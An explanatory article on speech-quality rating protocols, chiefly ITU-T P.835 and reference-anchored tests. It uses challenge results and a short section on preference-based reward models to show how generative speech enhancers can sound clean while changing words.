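# Rating protocols that separate perceived cleanliness from fidelity to a reference

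## Why is one quality score not enough?

A rating protocol specifies which people rate a machine's output, what they see or hear, and which questions they answer. Developers of speech filters, translation systems, image generators and chatbots all depend on these ratings. In many protocols, raters give one overall score, while in others they judge how clean or pleasing an output is separately from how faithful it is to an original recording, a source text or a prompt.

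A recording can sound cleaner after processing and yet be less faithful to the original speech. Suppose someone leaves a voicemail from beside a busy road: "take the tablets at nine". Software removes the traffic noise, and the message now sounds like a studio recording, but the voice says "five" instead of "nine". Measured averages show a similar pattern. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to type out what they heard in clips averaging 11 seconds. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right on noisy clips, but 69.0% after clean-up by SGMSE+, a generative system that synthesises speech step by step from the noisy recording and added random noise. Meanwhile, the score from SCOREQ, a model that predicts listeners' quality ratings on a five-point scale without access to the clean original, rose from 1.91 to 3.46.

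Of the five clean-up systems in that test, SGMSE+ had the best predicted quality and the worst word accuracy. The system with the best word accuracy, at 81.2%, had the lowest predicted quality. A team that chose by quality score would therefore have picked the system with which listeners got the fewest words right. However, the quality scores come from a model, not listeners. Word accuracy also drops when a listener gives up on a word, so not every lost word is a changed one.

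### Cleanliness, fidelity and the reference

Cleanliness is how free of noise, roughness or visible flaws an output seems when someone judges it by itself. For text, it is how fluent and polished the writing seems. Fidelity is how well an output preserves what is in the reference, which is the thing it should match.

The reference depends on the task. For cleaned-up speech, it is a clean recording of the same words; for a translation, the source text; for a summary or a sourced answer, the source document; and for a generated image or a chatbot's reply, the prompt. A clean recording fixes every word and the speaker's voice, whereas a prompt for "a red bicycle by a canal" leaves nearly the whole picture open, so raters have more room to disagree about fidelity to a prompt.

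A hallucination is content that the reference does not contain or support. In speech clean-up, *AuraSE* (2026) uses the term for fluent output that changes the words or the speaker's identity. Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *PASE* that the common reference-free quality metrics cannot effectively detect such changes.

Aalto University's *Subjective quality evaluation*, a chapter of a speech-processing textbook, lists noisiness, distortion and resemblance to the original as separate aspects of sound quality. It also mentions that some enhancement methods produce speech that sounds better than the undistorted original. Such speech sounds cleaner than its reference, but it can't be more faithful to the reference than the reference itself.

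### One number from many listeners

The simplest way to get a single score is absolute category rating (ACR). A listener hears one clip and picks a grade from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average over listeners is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Engineers use the same name for predicted scores, which is why ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* provides terms that show whether a given value came from human tests or from a model. (ITU is the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telephone and network standards.)

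ACR works well enough when outputs differ in one respect. Noise suppression is harder to rate because stronger suppression often damages the speech. A listener who hears a silent background and a slightly metallic voice may not know whether to answer 4 or 2. P.835, the ITU standard for testing noise suppressors, therefore has listeners rate the speech signal, the background noise and overall quality on separate scales.

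Naderi and Cutler (2021), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, report the reasoning behind the standard's 2003 edition. On a single scale, people can become confused about what "quality" should cover. Each person then weighs signal against noise in their own way, and these differences add error variance to the overall score and make it less reliable. The summary of the revision that ITU approved in July 2026, *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems and terminals*, gives the same rationale, that attending to each dimension in turn makes responses less uncertain than with ACR.

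Listeners who agree about both the background and the speech can still give different overall scores if they weight the two differently. Suppose they all think the background deserves a score *b* and the speech a score *s*, and each reports *w·b* + (1 − *w*)·*s*, with a personal weight *w* between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of their scores is then |*b* − *s*| times the standard deviation of *w*. If *b* and *s* are both 4, everyone answers 4 regardless of their weights. If *b* is 5, *s* is 2, and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A single scale is therefore noisiest for systems that make the background quiet but damage the speech.

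Recruiting more listeners reduces the error around the panel's average score, but it does not show how much weight the panel gave, on average, to cleanliness and to fidelity. A different panel may weigh them differently. Ratings of text have a similar problem. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examines single-score ratings of eight language models on emotionally expressive writing. Removing one of the three annotators changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases, and one model came first with one panel and last with another. Some reshuffling is expected with so few annotators. However, the average number of emojis a model produced also accounted for 78.7% of the variance in mean opinion score (MOS) between models. Emojis may well belong in emotional writing, but nobody could learn from the MOS alone that they were driving it.

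Even a precise average can hide a trade-off between background noise and speech quality. In a 2021 noise-suppression contest that used Naderi and Cutler's online version of P.835 as its main measure, two entries had overall scores of 3.42 and 3.37. The first was rated much better on background noise (4.52 against 3.76) but worse on speech (3.50 against 3.79). An engineer who saw only the overall scores would consider the two systems nearly equal and would not know whether to improve noise removal or speech quality in either one.

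### Preference labels and reward models

Developers of generative AI often don't use a rating scale. They show a rater two outputs for the same prompt and record which one the rater thinks is better overall, which gives them a pairwise preference label. They train a reward model on many of these labels to predict a score for any output, then use that score to train the generator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

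The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. The predicted share of raters who choose A depends only on the gap r_A − r_B. It is 50% when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted shares match the observed labels as closely as possible.

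Now take two outputs whose qualities are known. Output A scores 5 for cleanliness and 2 for fidelity. Output B scores 3 and 5. A rater who puts weight *w* on cleanliness and 1 − *w* on fidelity values them as follows:

- A: 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 3*w*
- B: 3*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 − 2*w*

A wins when 5*w* > 3, or *w* > 0.6. A rater who cares equally about both qualities chooses B, by 4 points to 3.5. The label only indicates whether the rater's *w* is above or below 0.6, so a rater with *w* = 0.61 and one who ignores fidelity entirely both choose A and produce the same label.

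Suppose 70% of raters choose A, which is more polished than B but less faithful to the reference. The formula gives A a reward ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. Because the reward model gives each output only one score, the scores don't show that A won on polish and lost on fidelity.

The number can also be wrong about what raters want on average. Suppose the 70% who chose A are nearly indifferent, each with *w* = 0.65, and the other 30% care a great deal about fidelity, with *w* = 0.1. A's lead is 5*w* − 3 points, which is 0.25 for the first group and −2.5 for the second. B is therefore ahead by almost 0.6 points on average, but the learned gap still favors A by 0.85 because a label doesn't record how strongly a rater felt.

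*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of the problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the private weight *w*. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their average probability of beating the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Fitting a model to numerical scores by least squares would instead recover the average value that raters place on each output. With only two outputs, the Borda winner is the one the majority chose.

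More comparisons could, in principle, recover the weights. Each pair of outputs has its own threshold, so the more pairs a rater judged, the more precisely an analyst could estimate *w*. But the analyst would need to know which labels came from the same rater and how each output scored on each quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that developers combine annotators' data anonymously, and an overall preference label doesn't include scores for the separate qualities.

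According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments keep only the majority vote and treat the other votes as noise. In the example, this replaces the 70/30 split with labels that are all "A". No finite gap gives A a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap until a penalty on large rewards or some other limit stops it.

Training the generator can magnify the error further. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the generator's original probability of producing an output by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the output's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If A's reward exceeds B's by 0.85, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 2.3 when *β* = 1 and about 69 when *β* = 5.

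A single score can still be useful. Halpern and colleagues accept that methods built on one reward have succeeded on tasks where raters largely agree. A telephone listener also forms one overall impression of a call, and P.835 keeps an overall scale to measure it. A single score becomes a problem when outputs improve one quality by worsening another, which generative systems can do very smoothly.

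### Two design choices

The example has so far assumed that raters know A's fidelity is 2, but without the reference they may not. A rater who hears only the cleaned voicemail has no reason to suspect that "five" is wrong, and might give A a 5 for fidelity. A then scores 5 for cleanliness and 5 for fidelity against B's 3 and 5, and wins for any cleanliness weight above zero. Asking this rater for two scores instead of one doesn't help, because the fidelity score is a guess.

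Designing a protocol therefore involves two independent decisions: how many questions the rater answers and what the rater can compare the output with. A rating is reference-free if the rater doesn't have the reference and reference-anchored if they do.

| | Reference hidden | Reference available |
|---|---|---|
| **One question** | ACR: hear one clip and grade it from bad to excellent | Degradation category rating (DCR): hear the original, then the processed clip, and grade how audible or annoying the degradation is |
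| **Several questions** | P.835: grade speech distortion, background noise and overall quality | Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM): read the source text and mark each translation error with a category and a severity |

Moving down the table addresses private weighting, because the rater no longer has to combine two judgements into one. Moving to the right addresses missing evidence. P.835 addresses only private weighting. Its speech scale measures how distorted the voice sounds, and a wrong word in a clear voice may not sound distorted. With DCR, the listener can catch the changed word but must still decide privately how much it counts against a quieter background, so DCR addresses only missing evidence.

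A pairwise preference label sits in the top row, and its column depends on what the rater had on screen. A rater comparing two chatbot replies can normally read the prompt, so the label is reference-anchored with respect to following the prompt. The label is reference-free if the rater compares two summaries of a report without having opened the report.

Giving listeners a reference makes the test less realistic. As Aalto University observes, a reference lets listeners judge more accurately, but telephone users never hear the original, so a side-by-side test measures something they do not experience. Often no clean original exists, so researchers start with clean speech and add the noise themselves.

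Asking separate questions also has a weakness, the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences the ratings of another. For example, a listener pleased by a silent background may also rate the voice as less distorted than it is. Correlated scores alone do not prove a halo effect, because work that is good in one respect is often good in others, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) points out for essay marking.

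## How does ITU-T P.835 separate noise from speech distortion?

In a P.835 test, each listener hears the same short clip three times and rates it on a different scale after each playing. Listeners never hear the clean original. Averaging the ratings over listeners gives three scores: SIG for the speech signal, BAK for the background noise and OVRL for overall quality.

### A trial, step by step

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, ran a laboratory test of this kind with 24 French and 24 Czech listeners. According to ETSI's *Speech quality performance in the presence of background noise* (2006), each clip lasted 4 seconds, with about a second of background noise on either side of two seconds of speech. A full trial took 24 seconds:

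1. The clip played. The listener ignored the background and had 4 seconds to grade how distorted the speech was.
2. The same clip played again. This time the listener ignored the speech and graded the background.
3. The clip played a third time, and the listener graded the whole sample "for purposes of everyday speech communication".

The background question came before the speech question in half of the trials. Balancing the order spreads any influence of the first grade on the second across both scales, but does not remove it. The overall question always came last, after the listener had attended to both the speech and the background.

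The test used these labels:

| Grade | Speech | Background | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not distorted | Not perceptible | Excellent |
| 4 | Slightly distorted | Perceptible but not annoying | Good |
| 3 | Somewhat distorted | Slightly annoying | Fair |
| 2 | Fairly distorted | Annoying | Poor |
| 1 | Very distorted | Very annoying | Bad |

ETSI took the background labels from a different ITU standard, P.831. On P.835's own background scale, 5 means "not noticeable" and 1 means "very intrusive", so a high BAK score means a quiet background, though BAK can easily be mistaken for the amount of noise.

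In Naderi and Cutler's online version, participants still have to listen to the clip three times, once before each grade. The software randomises the order of the first two questions for each batch of clips. Naderi and Cutler also tried playing the clip only once, which saved a lot of time but changed the scores significantly.

### Which edition is in force?

The revised edition of *Subjective test methodology for evaluating speech communication systems*, which ITU approved on 29 July 2026, is now in force, although ITU has so far issued it only in prepublished form. ITU's current page for the 2003 edition marks that edition as superseded. An older copy of the page still lists it as in force, but that copy predates the revision.

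The revision keeps the three scales. Its summary widens the scope from noise suppressors to speech in noise generally, and ITU lists the method as suitable for both device tests and simulations. The studies below all predate the revision and follow the 2003 edition.

### Twelve conditions with known damage

Every P.835 test should include twelve reference conditions, which are clips with known amounts of added noise and distortion. Listeners grade these clips like any others and don't compare other clips with them, so they are not references in the sense of an original that an output should match. Researchers include them to make listeners use the whole of each scale and to vary noise and speech damage independently.

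Noise is easier to control than speech distortion. Researchers mix recorded noise into the speech at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At 36 dB, the speech has about 4,000 times the power of the noise.

For speech damage, the 2003 edition used the Modulated Noise Reference Unit (MNRU). It multiplies random noise by the speech itself and adds the result back:

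y = x · (1 + 10^(−Q/20) · n)

Here x is the speech, n is random noise of unit strength, and Q sets the severity. The added noise has 1% of the speech's amplitude at Q = 40 and 40% at Q = 8. It rises and falls with the voice and vanishes in the pauses, so it is an artificial distortion of the speech rather than a steady background.

Noise suppressors damage speech in a different way. According to *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms* (Naderi, Mittag and colleagues, 2020), a suppressor that misjudges the noise may leave some of it behind, add artefacts such as stray musical tones, or remove parts of the speech. MNRU imitates none of these effects well. In preliminary tests, Naderi and Cutler also found that listeners gave software-generated MNRU clips higher scores than those reported in the standard. If listeners rate the worst speech anchor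 too highly, they have no example of what belongs at the bottom of the scale.

They therefore adopted twelve conditions from a 2019 ETSI specification. Its distortion comes from spectral subtraction, using a Wiener filter, which turns down each frequency band according to how much noise it estimates there. Because this is also roughly how many noise cancellers work, the damage sounds similar. The marked cells show which combinations the twelve conditions cover:

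| Speech distortion | No added noise | 36 dB | 24 dB | 12 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Mildest | ✓ | | | | |
| Moderate | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Strong | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Strongest | ✓ | | | | ✓ |

Only the noise changes along the top row, so BAK should fall while SIG stays roughly constant. Only the speech gets worse down the first column, so SIG should fall while BAK stays roughly constant. The three remaining cells combine noise with degraded speech, and the bottom-right one should get the lowest overall score.

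In 2021, ITU registered a project to update the reference degradations in P.835. The project has the same registration time and editor as the revision approved in 2026, so updating these degradations appears to have been the original reason for revising the standard. ETSI's *Speech quality in the presence of background noise* (2026) is the latest version of the specification that supplied the twelve conditions. ITU notes that the mobile standards body 3GPP uses the specification to set performance requirements for handsets.

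### Do online listeners agree with the laboratory?

P.835 began as a laboratory method, with controlled headphones and quiet rooms. Online participants use their own equipment, and noise in their homes can mask the noise in a clip. Naderi and Cutler screen them with a hearing test, a check on headphones and surroundings, and a round of training. They also mix in trap clips with an instruction to choose a particular score, and clips with a known answer. In the 2020 study, such checks disqualified 13% of submissions in one experiment and just over a quarter in the other.

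To validate the online version, Naderi and Cutler applied the twelve conditions to four recordings, two of men and two of women. They collected an average of 86 valid votes per condition and compared the scores with published laboratory results.

| Scale | Correlation with laboratory | Root-mean-square difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.925 | 0.73 |
| BAK | 0.984 | 0.51 |
| OVRL | 0.974 | 0.33 |

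The correlations are high, but constant offsets don't affect correlation. If the online panel had given every condition one point more than the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1. The last column shows that the scores themselves differed, by about 0.7 points for SIG. Sampling error doesn't explain this difference, since the average 95% confidence intervals for SIG were 0.17 online and 0.19 in the laboratory. It's also easier to get a high correlation with conditions that range from very good to very bad quality than with a set of similar products.

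An online SIG score of 3.5 should therefore not be compared directly with a laboratory score of 3.5. ETSI warned against such comparisons after its own test, in which French and Czech averages for the same kind of noise differed by up to 0.8 points. It is much safer to compare systems that the same panel rated in the same test.

The online test gives highly repeatable results. Naderi and Cutler ran 700 noisy clips through five noise suppressors, which gave 4,200 clips including the untreated ones. They had these rated five times, each time on a different day and by different people. The average correlation between runs was 0.99 on every scale. The rank correlation was 1.00 for BAK and OVRL and 0.94 for SIG. With only six conditions to rank, swapping two adjacent ones gives a rank correlation of 0.94.

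### How much do noise and distortion count?

With three scores for every system, researchers can use regression to estimate how much weight listeners gave, on average, to speech and to noise. Naderi and Cutler fitted this equation to the reference conditions and the results of the 2021 noise-suppression challenge:

OVRL = −0.844 + 0.644 · SIG + 0.452 · BAK

In the equation, each extra point of SIG adds 0.644 points to the predicted overall score and each extra point of BAK adds 0.452, so the speech rating counts about 1.4 times as much as the background rating. The equation accounts for 98% of the variance in the average overall scores.

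Hu and Loizou had earlier obtained a similar equation from a different collection of noisy speech:

OVRL = −0.0783 + 0.571 · SIG + 0.366 · BAK

Here speech counts about 1.6 times as much as noise. Both equations give about 4.6 for a clip rated a perfect 5 on both scales. But for a clip rated 1 on both, the newer equation gives 0.25, which is below the lowest possible grade, so it can't be right at the bottom of the range. On the validation data, the newer equation had a typical error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.51 for the older one. That comparison may overstate the newer equation's accuracy, because reference conditions were also used to fit it.

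Naderi and Cutler also found that overall quality in their validation test tended to lie close to the lower of the two component scores, which doesn't fit well with either equation. If overall quality always equaled the lower score, improving the higher one would not change it. In a linear equation, however, an extra point of BAK raises predicted overall quality by the same amount however bad the speech is.

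The challenge results suggest that the truth lies somewhere in between. Three entries in the results table have similar SIG scores but very different BAK scores:

| | BAK | SIG | OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated noisy speech | 2.61 | 3.89 | 2.77 |
| Team 16 | 3.76 | 3.79 | 3.37 |
| Team 33 | 4.48 | 3.77 | 3.58 |

From the untreated speech to team 16, BAK rises by 1.15 points and OVRL by 0.60, or about 0.52 per point of BAK. From team 16 to team 33, BAK rises by 0.72 and OVRL by 0.21, or about 0.29 per point. At team 16, the background is already about as good as the speech, so removing more noise still helps, but much less. These are only three rows and their SIG scores aren't quite identical, but the pattern is what we would expect if the weaker component affects OVRL more. If so, the coefficient of 0.452 is an average over regions where noise removal matters a lot and regions where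 it matters little.

### Two teams with opposite problems

The challenge was the INTERSPEECH 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge. The results for its first track cover 18 teams and a baseline system. Each entry received about 2,600 ratings, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 around each score.

The overall scores of teams 18 and 16, the two near-equal entries described earlier, are so close that the difference could be due to chance. Team 18 scored higher on BAK (4.52 against 3.76), and team 16 scored higher on SIG (3.79 against 3.50).

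The regression roughly indicates what each team should do next. The practical ceiling can be set at 4.88 for BAK, the score listeners gave the clean reference condition, and at 3.89 for SIG, the score of the untreated speech.

- Team 18 could gain 0.36 points of BAK, worth 0.36 × 0.452 = 0.16 points of overall quality. Avoiding all damage to the speech would gain it 0.39 points of SIG, worth 0.39 × 0.644 = 0.25.
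- Team 16 could gain 1.12 points of BAK, worth 0.51 points of overall quality, and 0.10 points of SIG, worth 0.06.

So team 18 should focus mainly on protecting the speech, and team 16 on removing more noise. The conclusion about team 16 is clearer, and the bend in the previous table would reduce the 0.51 somewhat.

Untreated speech had a SIG score of 3.89. Seventeen of the 19 systems scored lower, which means that listeners thought the speech sounded worse after those systems processed it. The two exceptions were team 38, at 3.92, and team 36, at 3.90, both within the margin of error of 3.89. Team 38 kept the speech intact by doing almost nothing, as its BAK score of 2.59 shows. Team 36 raised BAK by 2.05 points with no measurable harm to the speech, and won the track with an overall score of 3.78.

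The trade-off was severe for Team 28, whose background score rose from 2.61 to 3.60 while SIG fell from 3.89 to 2.86. Its overall score was 2.64, lower than that of the untreated recording. On background noise alone, Team 28 would have ranked above the untreated recording.

Removing more noise could also have raised the overall score only slightly. Naderi and Cutler put a perfect BAK of 5 and the untreated SIG of 3.89 into their equation and got an overall score of 3.92, only 0.14 above team 36. They concluded that a system would have to repair the speech itself to do much better, for example by removing room echo or the distortion of a poor microphone. That is riskier than suppressing noise because the system must produce a better voice than the one in the recording.

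### Do listeners keep the scales apart?

Listeners who are told to ignore the background may still let it influence their ratings of the speech. If this halo effect were strong, SIG and BAK scores would mostly rise and fall together, and the separate questions would add little.

Some of ETSI's results show that listeners' ratings on the two scales can move in opposite directions. In one pair of conditions, a woman speaks into a handset at a noisy crossroads, and a filter removes either 9 or 18 dB of noise. At 18 dB, the average Czech grade for the background rose from 2.46 to 3.50, while the grade for the speech fell from 3.79 to 2.96. The overall grade fell only slightly, from 3.17 to 3.04. French listeners showed the same pattern with smaller changes. This is one pair from a test with 432 conditions per language, so it shows only that the separation is possible. A weaker halo effect could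 still have reduced both changes.

The 2021 challenge is harder to interpret. Across all 20 rows of the results table, including the untreated speech, the correlation between BAK and SIG is −0.05. Excluding the untreated speech and team 38, which barely altered it, raises the correlation to about 0.46. That could be a halo effect, or the stronger teams may have been better at both removing noise and preserving speech.

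A test with more scales gives some further evidence. P.804 is an ITU standard for diagnosing problems in telephone conversations. It has four specific scales:

- noisiness
- coloration, which covers voices that sound muffled, thin or distant
- discontinuity, which covers choppy or uneven sound
- loudness

*Multi-Dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Cutler and Ristea, 2023) added scales for reverberation, speech signal and overall quality, making seven. Participants hear each clip once in full, then rate it on all seven scales while it loops, so they don't have to listen separately for each scale.

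When the researchers rated the entries to a 2023 speech-improvement contest with both P.835 and the seven-scale test, the system averages correlated at 0.964 for background noise, 0.954 for speech and 0.965 for overall quality. The team rankings were the same except that two teams tied under the seven-scale test. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that a single hearing changes P.835 scores, because scores can shift without much change in the order of the systems.

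The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups scales whose scores vary together. They left overall quality out and found three factors, which together explained 62% of the variance:

| Scale | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech signal | 0.82 | 0.48 | |
| Coloration | 0.79 | | |
| Loudness | 0.48 | | |
| Discontinuity | | 0.94 | |
| Noisiness | | | 0.74 |
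| Reverberation | | | 0.41 |

Each number is a loading, which measures how strongly a scale is associated with a factor. Loadings of 0.3 or less are left blank. Noisiness and speech signal loaded on different factors, which supports P.835's division between BAK and SIG. Naderi and colleagues describe the factors as orthogonal, meaning uncorrelated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because varimax rotation, the method they used, keeps factors uncorrelated by construction. The more informative result is therefore which scales loaded on the same factor.

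SIG seems to measure a mixture of coloration and discontinuity, since it correlates with both. A voice can therefore get a low SIG score for being muffled or for being choppy. These faults have different causes, so an engineer would want to know which one to fix.

Adding scales helps only if raters understand them, and they may not understand coloration. Experts rated 20 of the recordings, both untreated and as processed by nine systems. At the system level, online participants agreed closely with the experts on noisiness (a correlation of 0.97), speech signal (0.97) and overall quality (0.99), but the correlation for coloration was only 0.49.

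When the researchers repeated the test with new online participants, the system averages for coloration correlated at between 0.89 and 0.96 across runs. Ordinary listeners therefore seem to have a fairly stable idea of what a "colored" voice is, though it differs from the experts' idea. But the experts barely agreed with one another. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.267 for coloration and 0.256 for reverberation, so their ratings aren't enough to conclude that the online participants were wrong.

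This matters because coloration had the largest total effect on overall quality in that data set, 0.427 against 0.146 for noisiness. Noise counted for much more in the 2021 challenge. The 2023 challenge was about repairing speech, and many of its recordings had limited bandwidth, echo or lost data. The weights in a regression therefore depend partly on the clips in the test, so an equation fitted to noisy calls may not suit recordings with other faults.

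Developers want such diagnoses without having to recruit listeners. The June 2026 meeting that advanced the revised P.835 towards approval also advanced P.566, a new standard for machine-learning models that predict several dimensions of speech quality from the processed recording alone, according to ITU's *Executive Summary, SG12, June 2026* (2026). In the 2023 contest, scores from two earlier models, DNSMOS P.835 and NISQA, correlated with listeners' ratings at only 0.48 to 0.70.

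The study of language proficiency gives the most direct evidence on what the two component scales measure. Naderi and colleagues had native English speakers in the United States and native German speakers rate English, German and Mandarin recordings with the twelve reference conditions. Knowing the language made no significant difference to the ratings of background noise. But with a few exceptions, people rated the speech higher when it was in their own language, even though the researchers had degraded the recordings in all three languages in the same way.

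BAK thus seems to depend little on how easily a listener can follow the words, but SIG appears to depend partly on it. Strong background noise also seems to affect SIG. When English speakers heard undistorted speech against loud car noise, they graded the speech lower in German and Mandarin than in English. A plausible explanation is that native listeners can fill in words that the noise covers, whereas others hear a voice that's hard to follow. The researchers didn't formally test anyone's language skills, and the effects were small enough that the conditions ranked almost the same in every language. P.835 already calls for native listeners, which avoids most of the problem.

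## Why can clean speech with wrong words still score well?

Suppose two people leave the roadside voicemail about the tablets, one saying "at nine" and the other "at five". A lorry drowns out the last word in both recordings, and the clean-up software produces the same clear "five" for both. P.835 listeners would hear identical clips and have no basis for rating them differently on any scale, even though the first speaker said "nine".

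This limit applies to any score based on the processed recording alone, no matter how careful the listener is. Context sometimes helps. Most people would suspect an error if they heard "take the tablets at fine", but "at five" would seem as plausible as the original "at nine".

Rong and colleagues call wrong words "linguistic hallucinations" and changes to the speaker's voice "acoustic hallucinations". A listener who doesn't know the speaker can't detect a changed voice either, if it sounds natural.

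### Damage that listeners can hear

Older noise suppressors can muffle or delete a word, but they can't replace it with a different one because they have no model of speech. In *PROSE*, a 2017 P.835 test of such methods, the background and overall scores rose, but the speech signal score (SIG) barely improved.

*A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (Shetu, Habets and Brendel, 2026) mathematically describes the two broad groups of neural systems. A discriminative system learns one fixed output for each noisy input, often by minimising the mean squared error against clean speech. A generative system learns which clean recordings are likely given the noisy one, and produces one of them.

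If noise leaves "nine" and "five" equally likely, the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, a blur that is neither word. A generative system instead produces one clear word, which is wrong half the time. Listeners can hear the blur and mark it down, but they can't hear that the clear word is wrong.

### The URGENT 2025 listening test

Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025, *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*) found this problem in the URGENT 2025 challenge, a public contest. Each team had to build one system for seven kinds of damage, including noise, echo and lost data. The listening test followed P.808, the ITU standard for online tests, and used the single ACR scale rather than P.835. The published results cover English, German, Chinese and Japanese, with 150 clips per language and eight ratings per clip.

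The organisers also measured Levenshtein phone similarity (LPS). A phone is a single speech sound, such as the "f" in "five". Software converts the enhanced recording and the clean original into two sequences of phones, then counts the fewest substitutions, deletions and insertions that turn one sequence into the other:

LPS = 1 − (number of edits / number of phones in the original)

"Take the tablets at nine" has about 17 phones. Changing "nine" to "five" replaces two of them, so LPS is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. A single dangerous error therefore lowers the score only slightly, and LPS is more useful for finding systems that change speech often.

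The published table lists 13 systems. Three of them, and the untreated input, scored as follows:

| | MOS | LPS | LPS, English | LPS, German | LPS, Chinese | LPS, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 13 (generative) | 3.34 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| System 3 (hybrid) | 3.39 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| System 1 (discriminative) | 3.12 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
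| Untreated input | 1.91 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

System 13 had the second-highest MOS and the lowest phone similarity (LPS) of any system listed. System 1 had the highest LPS, but listeners rated it 0.22 points lower than system 13. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.06 for MOS and ±0.03 for LPS, so either difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

MOS and phone similarity correlate at about 0.51 across the other 12 systems, but at 0.08 with system 13 included. A plain quality score can therefore be a rough guide to whether systems preserved the speech sounds, but not when one of them produces convincing speech with the wrong sounds.

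The evidence is much stronger in Chinese than in English or German, where some other systems had phone similarity as low as system 13's or lower. In Chinese, system 13 scored 0.56, while the next-lowest system scored 0.70 and the untreated input scored 0.59. Yet listeners gave system 13's Chinese clips a MOS of 3.33, again the second-highest. Sach and colleagues also listened informally to its English and German output and found a lot of hallucination.

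Half of the clips were real recordings. Phone similarity requires a clean original, so the MOS and LPS averages probably don't cover exactly the same clips.

Sach and colleagues conclude that this kind of listening test may miss hallucinations. They recommend reporting MOS with a measure of intelligibility or phone similarity, and treating a high MOS accompanied by a drop in LPS as a warning sign.

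They also strongly recommend native listeners, but these are hard to guarantee online. The translated versions of their test asked workers only whether they were fluent. Native listeners would probably notice more of the invented words that sound like their language, but they still couldn't know that a clearly spoken "five" should have been "nine".

Sach and colleagues also suggest studying comparison tests, in which listeners hear two versions of a clip. If a word is "nine" in one version and "five" in the other, a listener knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. *Transcript-Supervised Post-Training of Generative Speech Enhancement on Real Recordings* (2026) used such a test to compare a generative system with a version further trained on transcripts. Listeners preferred the retrained version by 0.165 points on a scale from −3 to 3 at one training setting, and showed no significant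 preference at another.

### Would P.835 have caught it?

P.835 might do somewhat better than the URGENT test because its SIG question directs listeners' attention to the speech. They might then notice slurred or meaningless syllables that they would overlook when grading general quality. However, a non-exhaustive search found no P.835 test of a recent enhancer based on diffusion, flow matching or speech tokens, the main generative methods now in use.

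The closest match was *Speech Enhancement using Self-Adaptation and Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2020), in which ten people used the P.835 scales to rate several systems, including SEGAN, an early generative system. P.835 scores can't show whether SEGAN changed any words.

*Universal Speech Enhancement with Score-based Diffusion* (2022) tested a diffusion system by having 22 expert listeners choose between two enhanced versions of a clip. The listeners could also hear the distorted input, which might reveal a changed word unless noise had completely hidden the original.

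*Self-Supervised Speech Quality Estimation and Enhancement Using Only Clean Speech* (2024) reports a P.835 test in which 17 listeners gave the best background scores to a neural system trained only on clean speech. They gave it lower speech (SIG) scores than a system with the same structure trained on pairs of noisy and clean recordings. So the listeners noticed the damage that came with stronger noise removal, but this result is little evidence of whether they would notice natural-sounding substitutions.

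### Automatic predictors have the same blind spot

A model trained to predict listeners' ratings can't learn to penalise a changed word if those listeners didn't notice the change. Like the listeners, the model receives only the processed recording.

DNSMOS is a widely used model trained on P.835-style ratings to predict SIG, BAK and OVRL scores. Rong and colleagues applied it to 1,000 test recordings with known transcripts. They also used a speech recogniser to measure word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the known transcript.

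| | Predicted SIG | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated noisy speech | 1.72 | 14.4% |
| Clean original | 3.42 | 2.6% |
| TF-GridNet (discriminative) | 3.34 | 9.9% |
| LLaSE-G1 (generative) | 3.51 | 36.6% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 (commercial) | 3.56 | 21.3% |

Adobe's product got a higher predicted speech score (SIG) than the clean original, even though it raised the word error rate by about half compared with leaving the audio unprocessed. LLaSE-G1 also beat the original on SIG while making almost four times as many word errors as TF-GridNet. These scores are predictions rather than listeners' grades, but they show how a system can score well on SIG while getting more words wrong.

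*Back to Mel* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on speech with both noise and room echo. Metis, a generative system, had the highest DNSMOS overall score, 3.43, but its word error rate was 20.6%, against 9.7% for the untreated input. It also changed the voice, and software-measured similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.70 to 0.46.

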